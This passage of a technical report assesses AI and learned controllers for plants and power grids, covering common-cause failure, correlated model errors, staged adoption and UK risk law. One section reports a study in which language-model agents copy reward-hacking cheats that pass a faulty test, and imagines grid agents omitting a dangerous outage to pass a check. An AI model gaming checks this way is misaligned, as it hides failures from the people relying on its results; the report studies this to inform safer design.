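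Designers can sometimes build the guard so that conventional control keeps working if the guard stops. In Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's design, the filter only adds a correction to the inverter's ordinary frequency response. If the correction dropped to zero, the inverter would still respond to frequency as before, but with less protection against a deep dip. A learned controller that also works by adding a limited correction could fail in the same way, leaving the grid with its conventional response.

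## Failures that strike many systems at once

Engineers often install a second system in case the first one fails. If each fails on 1 demand in 100, both should fail on only 1 demand in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. But two pressure gauges may freeze on the same cold night, and two controllers that run the same faulty network will make the same mistake. Common-cause failures like these can also hit many sites at once. This is a particular risk with learned systems, because a supplier can install one model at hundreds of sites.

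### The beta-factor model

Engineers usually estimate this risk with the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the de facto choice because IEC 61508 includes it. A fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that strike all the units, and the rest strike each unit separately. If two units each have a PFD of q, the chance that both fail on the same demand is about

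βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both units fail is 0.001 from shared causes plus 0.009², or 0.000081, from separate ones. The total is about 1 in 900, far worse than the 1 in 10,000 for independent units. Shared causes account for a tenth of each unit's failures but more than 90% of the joint failures. Adding a third unit hardly helps, because shared causes still make all three fail on 1 demand in 1,000.

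Field data suggest that engineers have often assumed too low a value of β. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They propose raising β from an earlier handbook's 5% to 12% for shutdown valves, and from 6% to 15% for process transmitters. For two shutdown valves, each with a PFD of 0.01, this change raises the chance of a joint failure from about 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 780. The averages are only a rough guide to any one plant, since some installations had no common-cause failures of certain equipment and others had many.

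If two units run the same frozen network on the same readings, they always make the same mistakes, so β is 100% for errors in the network itself. The second copy protects only against hardware faults, such as a dead processor.

### Twenty sites with one model

Suppose 20 sites, each supplying 150 MW from solar panels and batteries, use the same learned controller. Whenever a disturbance hits the grid, each copy of the controller has a 1% chance of reacting wrongly and disconnecting its site. On average, 0.2 sites disconnect per disturbance, whether or not the failures are independent.

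The chance of losing many sites together is very different in the two cases. With independent failures, the chance of losing at least half the sites is about

(20 choose 10) · 0.01¹⁰ · 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

which is negligible. If a tenth of each site's failures come from a shared cause, the chance is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. With ten such disturbances a year, this would happen about once a century.

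Grid operators typically keep enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest single unit, such as a 1,200 MW reactor. That reserve would cover the loss of eight of these sites, but all 20 together supply 3,000 MW, so losing them at once could force the operator to cut customers off. An engineer who assesses one site at a time would miss this risk, because each site's failure rate matches what its supplier promised.

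The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because the model assumes that a shared cause fails every unit in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. Real sites differ in weather, equipment and local grid conditions, so a flaw in the controller might affect only some of them, though nine failures would be enough to exceed the reserve. The NRC groups components for this kind of analysis when they have a high potential to fail together, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings, and twenty copies of one controller meet that criterion.

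### Separately written programs

One possible remedy is to have several teams write the software independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this idea. Twenty-seven students at two universities worked from the same specification, and each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before it ran on a million more.

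The programs were individually reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The students were told not to discuss the work. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others and led different people to the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one application. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than engineers would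 calculate by assuming independence, not that they are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents came from five systems and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake involved fitting a circle around three points and appeared in all three languages.

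Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs, taking the majority answer. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which had failed 10,469 times alone. Voting did little against the widespread mistakes, and the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419.

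The programs in this experiment were ordinary code, so the result also matters for conventional control systems. If engineers use the same AI tool to write both a controller and its fallback, both may contain the same mistake even though neither contains a learned model.

### Correlated errors between learned models

Different learned models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

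For demand forecasting (a), correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging several models. If n forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%, whereas at 0.2 the reduction is 32%. The correlation may be different for models built to predict electricity demand, and ERCOT could use past days to calculate it for the seven models it averages.

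Owners may also want one language model to check another's work before a dispatcher relies on it. The dangerous case is when both accept the same false statement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate its probability from the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between the errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

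With error rates of 0.01 and a correlation ρ of 0.1, this gives about 1 in 900, as the beta-factor model did. So for rare failures, ρ has almost the same role as β.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using each model's internal activity to determine whether it judged a statement true or false. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

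Comparing models two at a time can also underestimate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a calculation based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the result is based on only 17 problems, but the result fits the idea behind the beta-factor model that some causes make every unit fail at once.

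None of these studies tested controllers in a plant or on a grid. Errors might be less correlated there if each controller trains on data from its own site, or more correlated if a supplier trains them all in the same simulator.

### Agents that copy one another

Language-model agents can also pick up bad habits from each other after they are installed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming tasks with one faulty test that legitimate code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents and six leading models.

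In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they could read a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread. Behaviour also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

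This doesn't directly affect a column controller that reads temperatures and sets a valve, because such a controller has no access to other controllers' work. It matters more for agents that share a record of grid studies. Suppose an automatic check rejects any study in which the simulation of an outage fails to reach a solution. One agent passes by leaving out an outage the simulation can't solve, and the others copy it. All their studies then omit the same outage, which may be the most dangerous one. Testing each agent alone would have underestimated β.

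Vaid's experiments show clearly that exposure causes copying, but not how often it would happen in a control room. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Al-Refai and colleagues also warn that one agent's small errors can spread through a network of agents. Owners should therefore test agents as a group, and an agent that checks a study should not see how earlier agents got their studies accepted.

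### How one cause reaches many learned systems

Buying from a second supplier protects against only some of the causes that learned systems can share.

| Shared cause | Example | Would a second supplier help? |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | A flaw affects every product built on one language model | Only if its product uses a different model |
| Training data or simulator | The simulator never included a loss of cooling | Only if it uses other data |
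| Update | A faulty new version reaches every site overnight | Yes, if it releases updates separately |
| Cloud service | An outage cuts every site off from its controller | Only if it uses a different cloud |
| Sensor fault | Gauges of one type freeze in cold weather | No, if its controller reads the same type |
| Attack | A false reading that fools one controller fools every copy | Partly; the attacker may have to find another |
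| Price or frequency signal | Thousands of batteries start charging at the same moment | No, if its controllers react in the same way |

Supplier concentration makes several of these causes more likely. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* warns that a handful of companies build the large models that other sectors depend on, so a vulnerability in one model can spread to the software built on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, describe a similar dependence on a few cloud companies and add that people will have fewer chances to step in as AI replaces workers. These concerns apply mainly to language models and cloud services. A small network that a plant trains on its own data and runs on its own computer depends on neither, but it may still share sensors and a simulator with other systems.

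An attack also breaks the assumption that failures happen at random. In the 20-site example, the shared failure occurs in 1 disturbance in 1,000. An attacker who knew how to trigger it could do so on the coldest evening of the year.

Controllers can cause trouble without failing. Suppose the controllers of 200,000 home batteries have all learned to start charging at 1 p.m., when electricity is cheapest. If each battery draws 5 kW, demand jumps by 1,000 MW within moments. PFD and β don't capture this because every battery is working as designed, so the grid operator has to simulate the batteries together. A random delay for each battery would spread out the jump, much as it does for solar inverters that reconnect after an outage.

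### The Blue Cut fire and the CrowdStrike update

One incident that did not involve learned systems shows how quickly a shared cause can affect many systems. ESIG's *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV* reports 15 faults on high-voltage lines during the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California in August 2016. After one of these faults, which protection equipment cleared normally, solar plants over a wide area cut their output by about 1,200 MW, as much as a large reactor produces.

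The plants were still connected to the grid. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* explains that some inverters reacted to a false, almost instantaneous frequency reading, while others were set to stop supplying power when the voltage was more than 10% from normal. These responses protected the individual inverters, but together they cut the power supplied to the grid during a disturbance.

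The incident is also evidence against relying on a large number of suppliers to prevent simultaneous failures. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) counts 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers. All ten had designed or configured equipment that could not ride through the same brief event, though the reported reasons for stopping varied and included low frequency, low voltage and high voltage.

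Two similar losses followed in California, and NERC investigated them in its *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report*. In Texas, a fault at a single power plant also led solar plants up to 200 miles away to cut their output by 1,178 MW, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022).

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 came from an update that sent new threat-detection data to the company's security software on Windows computers. The data required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) describes this mismatch as the most prominent of several shortcomings behind the crash. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

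The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that this was under 1% of all Windows machines, yet it disrupted hospitals and airlines. Recovery took much longer than the mistake itself. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. A second Windows server running the same software would not have protected an operator, because the update could crash both.

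### Different suppliers, or one well-tested model

Using several suppliers can limit the damage, despite the Blue Cut experience. Suppose the 20 solar sites are split equally among one, two or four models, and a tenth of each site's failures strike every site with the same model. The middle column below assumes that different models never fail from the same cause. The last column assumes that a tenth of these shared failures strike all the models, as the Blue Cut fault did.

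| Models in use | Chance of losing at least half the sites, models unrelated | Chance if some causes strike all models |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 530 |
| Four | About 1 in 170,000 | About 1 in 9,500 |

Using two models instead of one nearly doubles the chance of losing at least half the sites, because a flaw in either can disable ten of them, or 1,500 MW. It also makes losing all 20 much less likely. With four models, a flaw in one removes only 750 MW, which is within the 1,200 MW reserve. Operators could therefore limit how many sites depend on one model, so that those sites' combined output never exceeds the reserve.

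Each additional model costs money. According to Shape of Code, N independent programs have traditionally cost about N times as much as one. AI tools have made programs cheaper to write, but the owner still has to test and maintain each version. Splitting a fixed budget among several models may leave all of them poorly tested.

For instance, 3,000 failure-free tests support a PFD claim of 0.001 for one shutdown network. If the owner divides the tests among three networks, each can claim only 0.003. With a two-out-of-three vote, the chance of failure is about

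0.003β + 3 × (0.003(1 − β))²

With β at 10%, the result is 0.0003, three times better than the single well-tested network. But if β is more than about a third, the single network is better. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.26 and 0.36, which fall on either side of this limit, so voting would make little difference for errors as correlated as those.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example in favour of using one good model instead of a vote among several. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions, while a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select the right answer. Models that were wrong on a question usually chose the same wrong answer.

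Choosing models that measurably differ protects against shared failures better than counting suppliers does. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, since answers with similar patterns compress better. Groups of five models chosen for low similarity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, a real but modest gain. A plant owner could measure differences more directly by running the candidate controllers on the same recorded upsets and counting how often they fail together.

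### Staggered updates

Staggering updates costs less than buying several models. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Staggering updates is less effective against faults that rarely appear. Suppose the owner of the 20 sites runs a new controller at one site for 30 days, then at five sites in total for another 30, and then installs it at the other 15. If a fault appears about once every ten days at each site, the owner has a 95% chance of finding it at the first site. If it appears about once a year, that chance is 8%, and the chance of finding it before the last 15 sites get the controller is only 39%. A fault that appears only in a regional heatwave could go unnoticed throughout the rollout and then strike all 20 sites at once.

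The delay also means that the last sites wait two months for any improvement, and the owner has to support two versions in the meantime. A security update may be too urgent to hold back that long, because attackers can exploit the old weakness until the update is installed. Running the update at a few sites for a few hours first would still catch any immediate crashes.

### A conventional fallback with its own sensors

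A conventional fallback is less likely than a learned one to share a flaw with a learned controller. It needs no training data, and its owner can keep it off the cloud and update it separately. Suppose the controller and its fallback each fail 1 time in 100. If using a conventional fallback cuts the fraction of failures with a shared cause from 10% to 2%, the chance that both fail falls from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 3,400.

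The fallback needs its own sensors so that it doesn't fail along with the learned system. Hauge and colleagues' figure of 15% for transmitters shows that even separate instruments often fail from shared causes, such as faulty maintenance or cold weather. Using a different type of instrument, or having a different crew calibrate it, would reduce these shared failures. The owner has to pay for the extra instruments and for regular tests of the fallback.

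An operator is a weaker fallback when many sites fail together. In the earlier column example, the alarm sounded after 4 minutes, the operator needed another 10 to respond, and the pressure reached the shutdown limit after 40. If one operator in a remote control room supervises five such columns and they all fail at once, the operator, taking them in turn, would finish with them at minutes 14, 24, 34, 44 and 54. The last two would reach the shutdown limit before the operator had dealt with them. An operator who realised that all five had the same fault might need only 5 minutes for each column after the first, and could then save them all. A conventional loop at each column would not depend on the operator realising this.

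Because a grid can't be turned off harmlessly, a fallback for the 20 solar sites should hold their output steady if it can do so safely. It should reconnect stopped sites a few at a time.

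## Comparing the options for a single function

A fallback with its own sensors costs money every year, and so does testing each new version of a learned system. The owner has to weigh these costs, and any extra failures, against what the learned system saves. The four options are conventional control, learned advice to an operator, learned control inside a conventional guard, and learned control backed up only by the operator and the existing shutdown system.

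### The parts of the sum

The yearly value of a learned option, compared with conventional control, is

V = G − A/T − F − ΔS − ΔC

- G is the operating gain, such as cheaper steam, after the cost of buying and running the software.
- A is the cost of assurance for one version, and T is the number of years until the next retraining.
- F is the yearly upkeep of the fallback, including practice for operators.
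- ΔS is the change in expected loss from failures at a single site.
- ΔC is the change in expected loss from common-cause failures.

Conventional control has a value of zero because every term measures a difference from it. As before, a fair baseline is the best conventional controller the owner could reasonably install.

The limit on tolerable risk to people is separate from the sum, and an option that exceeds that limit is ruled out, however much it saves.

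### Column temperature (b)

The figures in this example are illustrative, apart from the value of a death. Suppose the column uses £2 million of steam a year. Learned control alone would save 5% of it. Adding a guard would reduce the saving to 4%, because the guard would sometimes restrain the controller. If the system only gave advice, operators would follow enough of it to save 2%. Developers retrain the model every two years, and testing each version costs £20,000 for advice, £60,000 for guarded control and £100,000 for learned control alone.

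The expected loss depends on how often the pressure reaches the shutdown limit. Each time, the plant loses £30,000 of production even if the shutdown works. With a PFD of 0.005, one demand in 200 ends in an accident that costs £15.5 million in damage and lost production and kills two people. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a workplace death to society at £2,264,000, which brings the total to about £20 million. One extra demand a year therefore adds an expected loss of

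£30,000 + 0.005 × £20 million = £130,000

As in the earlier guard example, there are 0.1 demands a year under conventional or guarded control and one a year under learned control alone. Operators who accept bad advice add one demand every 50 years. The company runs five such columns on the same model, and once in 50 years a shared fault upsets them all. That costs £500,000 more than five separate upsets would, which averages £2,000 a year per column.

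| £ thousand a year, per column | Learned advice | Learned control in a guard | Learned control alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating gain | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Assurance | −10 | −30 | −50 |
| Upkeep of the fallback | −5 | −15 | −10 |
| Single-site failures | −3 | 0 | −117 |
| Common-cause failures | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Yearly value | 22 | 33 | −79 |

Guarded control is the best option, but only by a small margin. It breaks even with conventional control if it saves 2.4% of the steam, and with advice if it saves 3.5%. If the column already has a good predictive controller and learning would save only half as much, guarded control loses £7,000 a year and advice gains about £2,000, which hardly justifies the work.

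Advice also becomes the better choice if the model needs retraining more often than every 16 months. If it needs retraining more often than about every 11 months, guarded control does worse than conventional control.

Learned control alone would need to save 9% of the steam to break even. At a saving of 5%, it matches guarded control only if it adds less than one demand every 26 years. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 78 column-years without an extra demand, which is almost 16 years of running all five columns.

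### A limit that no saving can buy off

If learned control alone saved 15% of the steam, it would be worth £121,000 a year. The owner should still reject it because of the risk to the people who work near the column.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 account of how the British regulator HSE makes decisions, puts the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. A worker faces other hazards too, so the company might allow this column only a tenth of the worker's limit, or 1 in 10,000. If an accident has a 10% chance of killing the most exposed worker, that worker's yearly risk of death is 1 in 20,000 under conventional or guarded control and 1 in 2,000 under learned control alone, which is five times the company's limit.

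Engineers can also start from the limit and work out the PFD that a safety function needs. Jahanian describes the usual procedure, which derives this PFD from the gap between the estimated and the tolerable frequency of accidents. Here the tolerable frequency is one accident in 1,000 years, so with one demand a year the shutdown would need a PFD of 0.001. Its PFD is 0.005, which is too high.

One argument for a separate limit is fairness, since the worker bears the risk while the company keeps the steam savings. HSE says such limits start from everyone's unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk. But fixed limits often lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, at disproportionate cost. They also rarely constrain owners, because most British industries do much better than the limits require, so an owner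 who only had to stay below 1 in 1,000 could make most plants much more dangerous.

### The "reasonably practicable" test

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when those risks are already below a set limit. Regulators usually call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than the monetary value of its benefits.

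Suppose a second pressure sensor for the guard costs £10,000 a year and cuts accidents on the column from 0.0005 a year to 0.0001. It prevents about £8,000 of expected loss a year, £2,000 less than it costs, so its net value is negative. Under the British method, the owner subtracts the £6,200 of avoided damage and lost production from the cost. That leaves £3,800 to prevent £1,800 of harm to people, a ratio of cost to harm prevented of about two. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the British nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, cites a suggested factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is about two when the risk is low and around ten when it is high. By that rule of thumb, the owner has to buy the sensor.

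The test also makes it hard to trade protection for savings. HSE does not let owners use cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing good practice. Its note *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, since withdrawn, ruled out accepting a less protected but significantly cheaper option. ONR adds that cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, and that the owner's ability to afford a measure is irrelevant. Learned control alone would fail on these grounds even if the risk to workers were within the limit.

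The choice between a pure limit and ALARP is partly a choice about where to accept uncertainty. A limit is easier to check. ALARP gives better protection when improvements are cheap, but its test of "grossly disproportionate" has no agreed meaning. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a judgment that called the phrase an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, and a government taskforce proposed in 2025 to require only what is proportionate. UK ministers promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define the phrase in law for nuclear employers. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that progress on the wider reforms has been slow, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were over 90 days late by the end of September.

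The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed to regulate radiation exposure by limits alone, dropping the duty to keep exposure as far below those limits as is reasonably achievable (Brumfiel 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

### Relieving an overloaded line (c)

On the grid with 30 overloads a year that need switching, dispatchers now relieve many of them by moving production between power stations, which is expensive. Suppose learned advice saves £8,000 per overload, guarded control saves £13,000 because it acts sooner, and learned control alone saves £14,000. The grid changes enough each year that the learned system must be retrained.

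A bad switching action that cuts off one town costs £1 million. Dispatchers make this mistake in 1 of every 1,000 overloads, and so does the policy with a guard. The policy alone makes it in 1 of every 100.

The common-cause loss comes from severe storms, which occur once every five years. If the policy and its guard rely on the same outdated grid data, they can make the same mistake on several lines and cause a regional blackout that costs £2 billion. Suppose the added chance of such a blackout is 1 in 4,000 per storm for guarded control (1 in 20,000 per year), 1 in 400 for learned control alone (1 in 2,000 per year) and 1 in 20,000 for advice (1 in 100,000 per year).

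| £ thousand a year | Learned advice | Learned control in a guard | Learned control alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating gain | 240 | 390 | 420 |
| Assurance | −100 | −150 | −400 |
| Upkeep of the fallback | −20 | −100 | −100 |
| Single-site failures | 0 | 0 | −270 |
| Common-cause failures | −20 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Yearly value | 100 | 40 | −1,350 |

Advice is the best choice here. It breaks even at a saving of about £4,700 per overload. Guarded control needs a saving of £11,700 per overload to break even and £15,000 to match advice. Lines at 140% of their rating would still need the pre-approved switching plans described earlier.

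The answer depends mostly on the chance of a blackout, which is the least certain input. Guarded control would be better than advice if it added a blackout risk of less than 1 in 50,000 a year, and worse than conventional control if it added more than about 1 in 14,000. No realistic test could distinguish between these two levels of risk.

HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year, but that criterion is for major industrial sites. A grid would need its own limit, perhaps that no new system may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a regional blackout. Guarded control would meet that limit, but learned control alone would not.

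### The forecast (a) and the shutdown (d)

Learned advice is easy to justify for the demand forecast, because a new model is quick to test and the old one is simple to keep as a fallback. It is not justified if the learned model makes larger errors on extreme days, or if the old model is already about as accurate.

For the overpressure shutdown, a relay already enforces the pressure limit, so replacing it with a network gains nothing and adds the cost of assurance. A network that could only trip the plant earlier might prevent some accidents, but the expected loss from accidents on this column under conventional control is only £10,000 a year, so one needless trip every three years would cancel the benefit of even a perfect network. A network might be worth using on a process where dangerous reactions are more frequent and no single threshold can detect them.

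### The owner's loss and society's loss

The table for (c) includes everyone's losses. If the grid company itself lost only £20 million in the £2 billion blackout and £100,000 when a town lost power, guarded control would be worth £139,000 a year to the company and advice £120,000. The company would then choose guarded control, although advice is worth £60,000 a year more to society.

The gap can be much wider when many owners share a model. In the earlier example, 20 solar sites of 150 MW each use a common controller, and the grid has a reserve of 1,200 MW. If all 20 disconnect for two hours, each owner loses 300 MWh of sales, worth £15,000 at £50 per MWh. After the reserve is used, customers still lose 3,600 MWh, which costs them £36 million at £10,000 per MWh. If this happens once a century, each owner's expected loss is £150 a year, while each site's share of the customers' expected loss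 is £18,000 a year. A controller that earned each site £10,000 a year would therefore be profitable for all 20 owners but make society worse off.

Similarly, employers bear only a small part of the cost of accidents at work. HSE puts the cost of a death at £2,264,000, of which the employer bears £111,200, or about 5%, and most of the rest falls on the person who died. This makes little difference to the choice for the column in (b), because an accident would also wreck the owner's plant.

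Safety law only partly closes the gap. ONR tells its inspectors to leave out risks and costs beyond an owner's undertaking and influence. If a regulator applied the same rule to the solar sites, each owner could make a sound case for its own site, but no case would cover the loss of all 20.

### What the sum handles badly

HSE warned in its withdrawn note that estimates of how often accidents happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An owner who doesn't know the failure rate can calculate the rate at which a different option would become the better choice, then ask whether any evidence could rule that rate out.

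This works quite well for the guarded column. The limit of one accident in 1,000 years allows 0.2 demands a year on the shutdown. Since the guard fails one time in ten, the limit allows it to intervene at most twice a year. By counting interventions, the company can tell within a year or two whether its estimate was badly wrong. The company has no such early check on the blackout risk in (c), which is a reason to prefer the option that depends on that risk least.

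Jahanian notes that some analysts label harms "minor" or "major" to avoid the unpleasant task of putting a price on a life. The labels still imply a price, because someone has to decide how many minor harms equal a major one. But the averages behind a price can also mislead. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas use in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, yet HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks. An owner should list harms that are hard to price beside the total and not invent a figure for them.

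**Distant harms.** An analyst normally reduces future amounts to their value today. HSE recommends a rate of 3.5% a year for costs and an effective 1.5% for health and safety benefits, since people value safety more as they become richer. If preventing an injury in 20 years' time is valued at £100,000, that benefit is worth about £74,000 today at 1.5% and £50,000 at 3.5%.

**Decisions that are hard to reverse.** Suppose the column's owner scraps the conventional loop and the guard, saving £15,000 a year in upkeep, or £75,000 over five years. If the learned controller later has to be removed, rebuilding the old system costs £400,000 and a year of poor operation costs another £500,000. Keeping the old system is cheaper if the chance of needing it again within five years is more than about 8%, even before counting any risk to people. Money may not be enough to restore it if the operators who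 could run the column by hand have retired. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to specify in their contracts when they can switch off a product's AI features, which costs little and preserves the option of going back.

### Staged adoption

An owner can reduce much of this uncertainty by adopting a learned system in stages. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on test equipment, first with rough simulations and then with more realistic ones, before the system enters production. It can then run in shadow mode, then give advice, and finally take limited control, for example of the steam valve between 45 and 55% while an operator watches.

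Each stage provides information but costs money. Suppose the column's owner estimates a 60% chance that guarded control will save 4% of the steam and gain £33,000 a year, and a 40% chance that it will save only 1.5% and lose £17,000 a year. A six-month trial costs £20,000 and shows which is true. If the owner has to keep the controller for five years once it is installed, installing it immediately is worth £65,000 on average, and holding the trial first is worth £69,000. If the owner can remove it after one bad year, installing it immediately is worth £92,000, so the trial is not worth its price. On financial grounds, staging is therefore worthwhile mainly when a mistake is hard to undo, but where people could get hurt, the owner needs the early stages anyway.

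A reasonable rule is to move up only if the next stage would stay within the tolerable-risk limit, even on a cautious reading of the evidence, and would have a higher yearly value than the present stage. For the column, the first condition requires showing that the guard intervenes less than twice a year. No more than six interventions in six column-years would show this with 95% confidence, and five columns would take about 14 months to accumulate that much operation. The guard intervenes less when the controller has limited control, so the owner should widen the controller's range in steps and keep counting interventions.

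Moving back should take less evidence than moving up. The owner might return to advice after three interventions in a quarter, or whenever the past year's savings fall below what advice would have saved. Someone should write these thresholds down before the system goes live, because managers who have spent two years on a project will find reasons to delay moving back.

Stages help less with (c). A year of shadow running covers about 30 overloads. If the policy handles them all correctly, the utility can be 95% confident only that the policy fails in at most 1 in 10. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100 would take ten years without an error, and hardly any of the overloads in that time would come from the storms that matter most. The utility would have to rely on simulated storms, so it has good reason to stay at the advice stage for a long time.

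### Other published methods

The closest published relative of this sum is a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman compare the expected cost of each from its rates of missed failures and false alarms, the cost of each kind of error, and how often failures occur:

expected cost = P(failure) × P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

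Suppose a miss costs £100,000 and a false alarm £1,000. An operator misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal hours, while the machine misses 1% and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. If a failure occurs in 1 hour in 100, the operator's errors cost an average of about £101 an hour and the machine's £20. If it occurs in 1 hour in 10,000, the operator's errors cost £2 and the machine's £10. The better choice therefore depends on how rare the failure is, as well as on which option is more accurate. The rule is simpler than the net-value sum but leaves out assurance, the fallback and shared failures, which decided most of the examples above.

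Safety regulators and industry bodies have methods for choosing among protective measures. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) sets one out for pipeline operators. These methods usually help an owner decide whether to pay for more safety, but the owner of a learned system is often deciding whether to accept a little more risk for a saving.

ONR also describes a multi-criteria method, in which a team scores options on weighted safety and performance factors. Under weighted scoring, a very low cost can make up for poor safety, so ONR has the team set out the minimum legal requirements first and begin with the safest option. In the net-value comparison, the tolerable-risk limit prevents this. Scoring is more convenient when nobody can put a price on the harms, but two teams with different weights can reach opposite answers, and the weights are harder to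 check against evidence than a failure rate or a steam bill.

*A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (Hauptman, 2025) describes a method that uses no numbers. An organisation first asks whether it is short of people for work it has always done or needs a skill it has never had. It then considers what role an AI would have in the team and what its colleagues would need from it. Hauptman thinks AI is almost always worthwhile when the skill is new, which seems too generous for functions that can hurt people. But the first question is useful because the net-value sum assumes that the owner can hire operators for the fallback at a known wage. A waterworks that has advertised for an operator for a year without success can't staff that fallback at any wage in the table, so it should compare only the options it has the staff to run.

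## Who makes the decision and who checks it

An owner can work out which option is worth most to the company, but may not have the authority to adopt it. Owners also bear only part of the loss from a failure, which is a good reason for someone else to check their choice. The main approval regimes differ in who decides, when and on what evidence, and in how they treat changes to a model. Most of their rules date from a time when equipment stayed the same until someone replaced it.

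| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence | When the outside check comes | If the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
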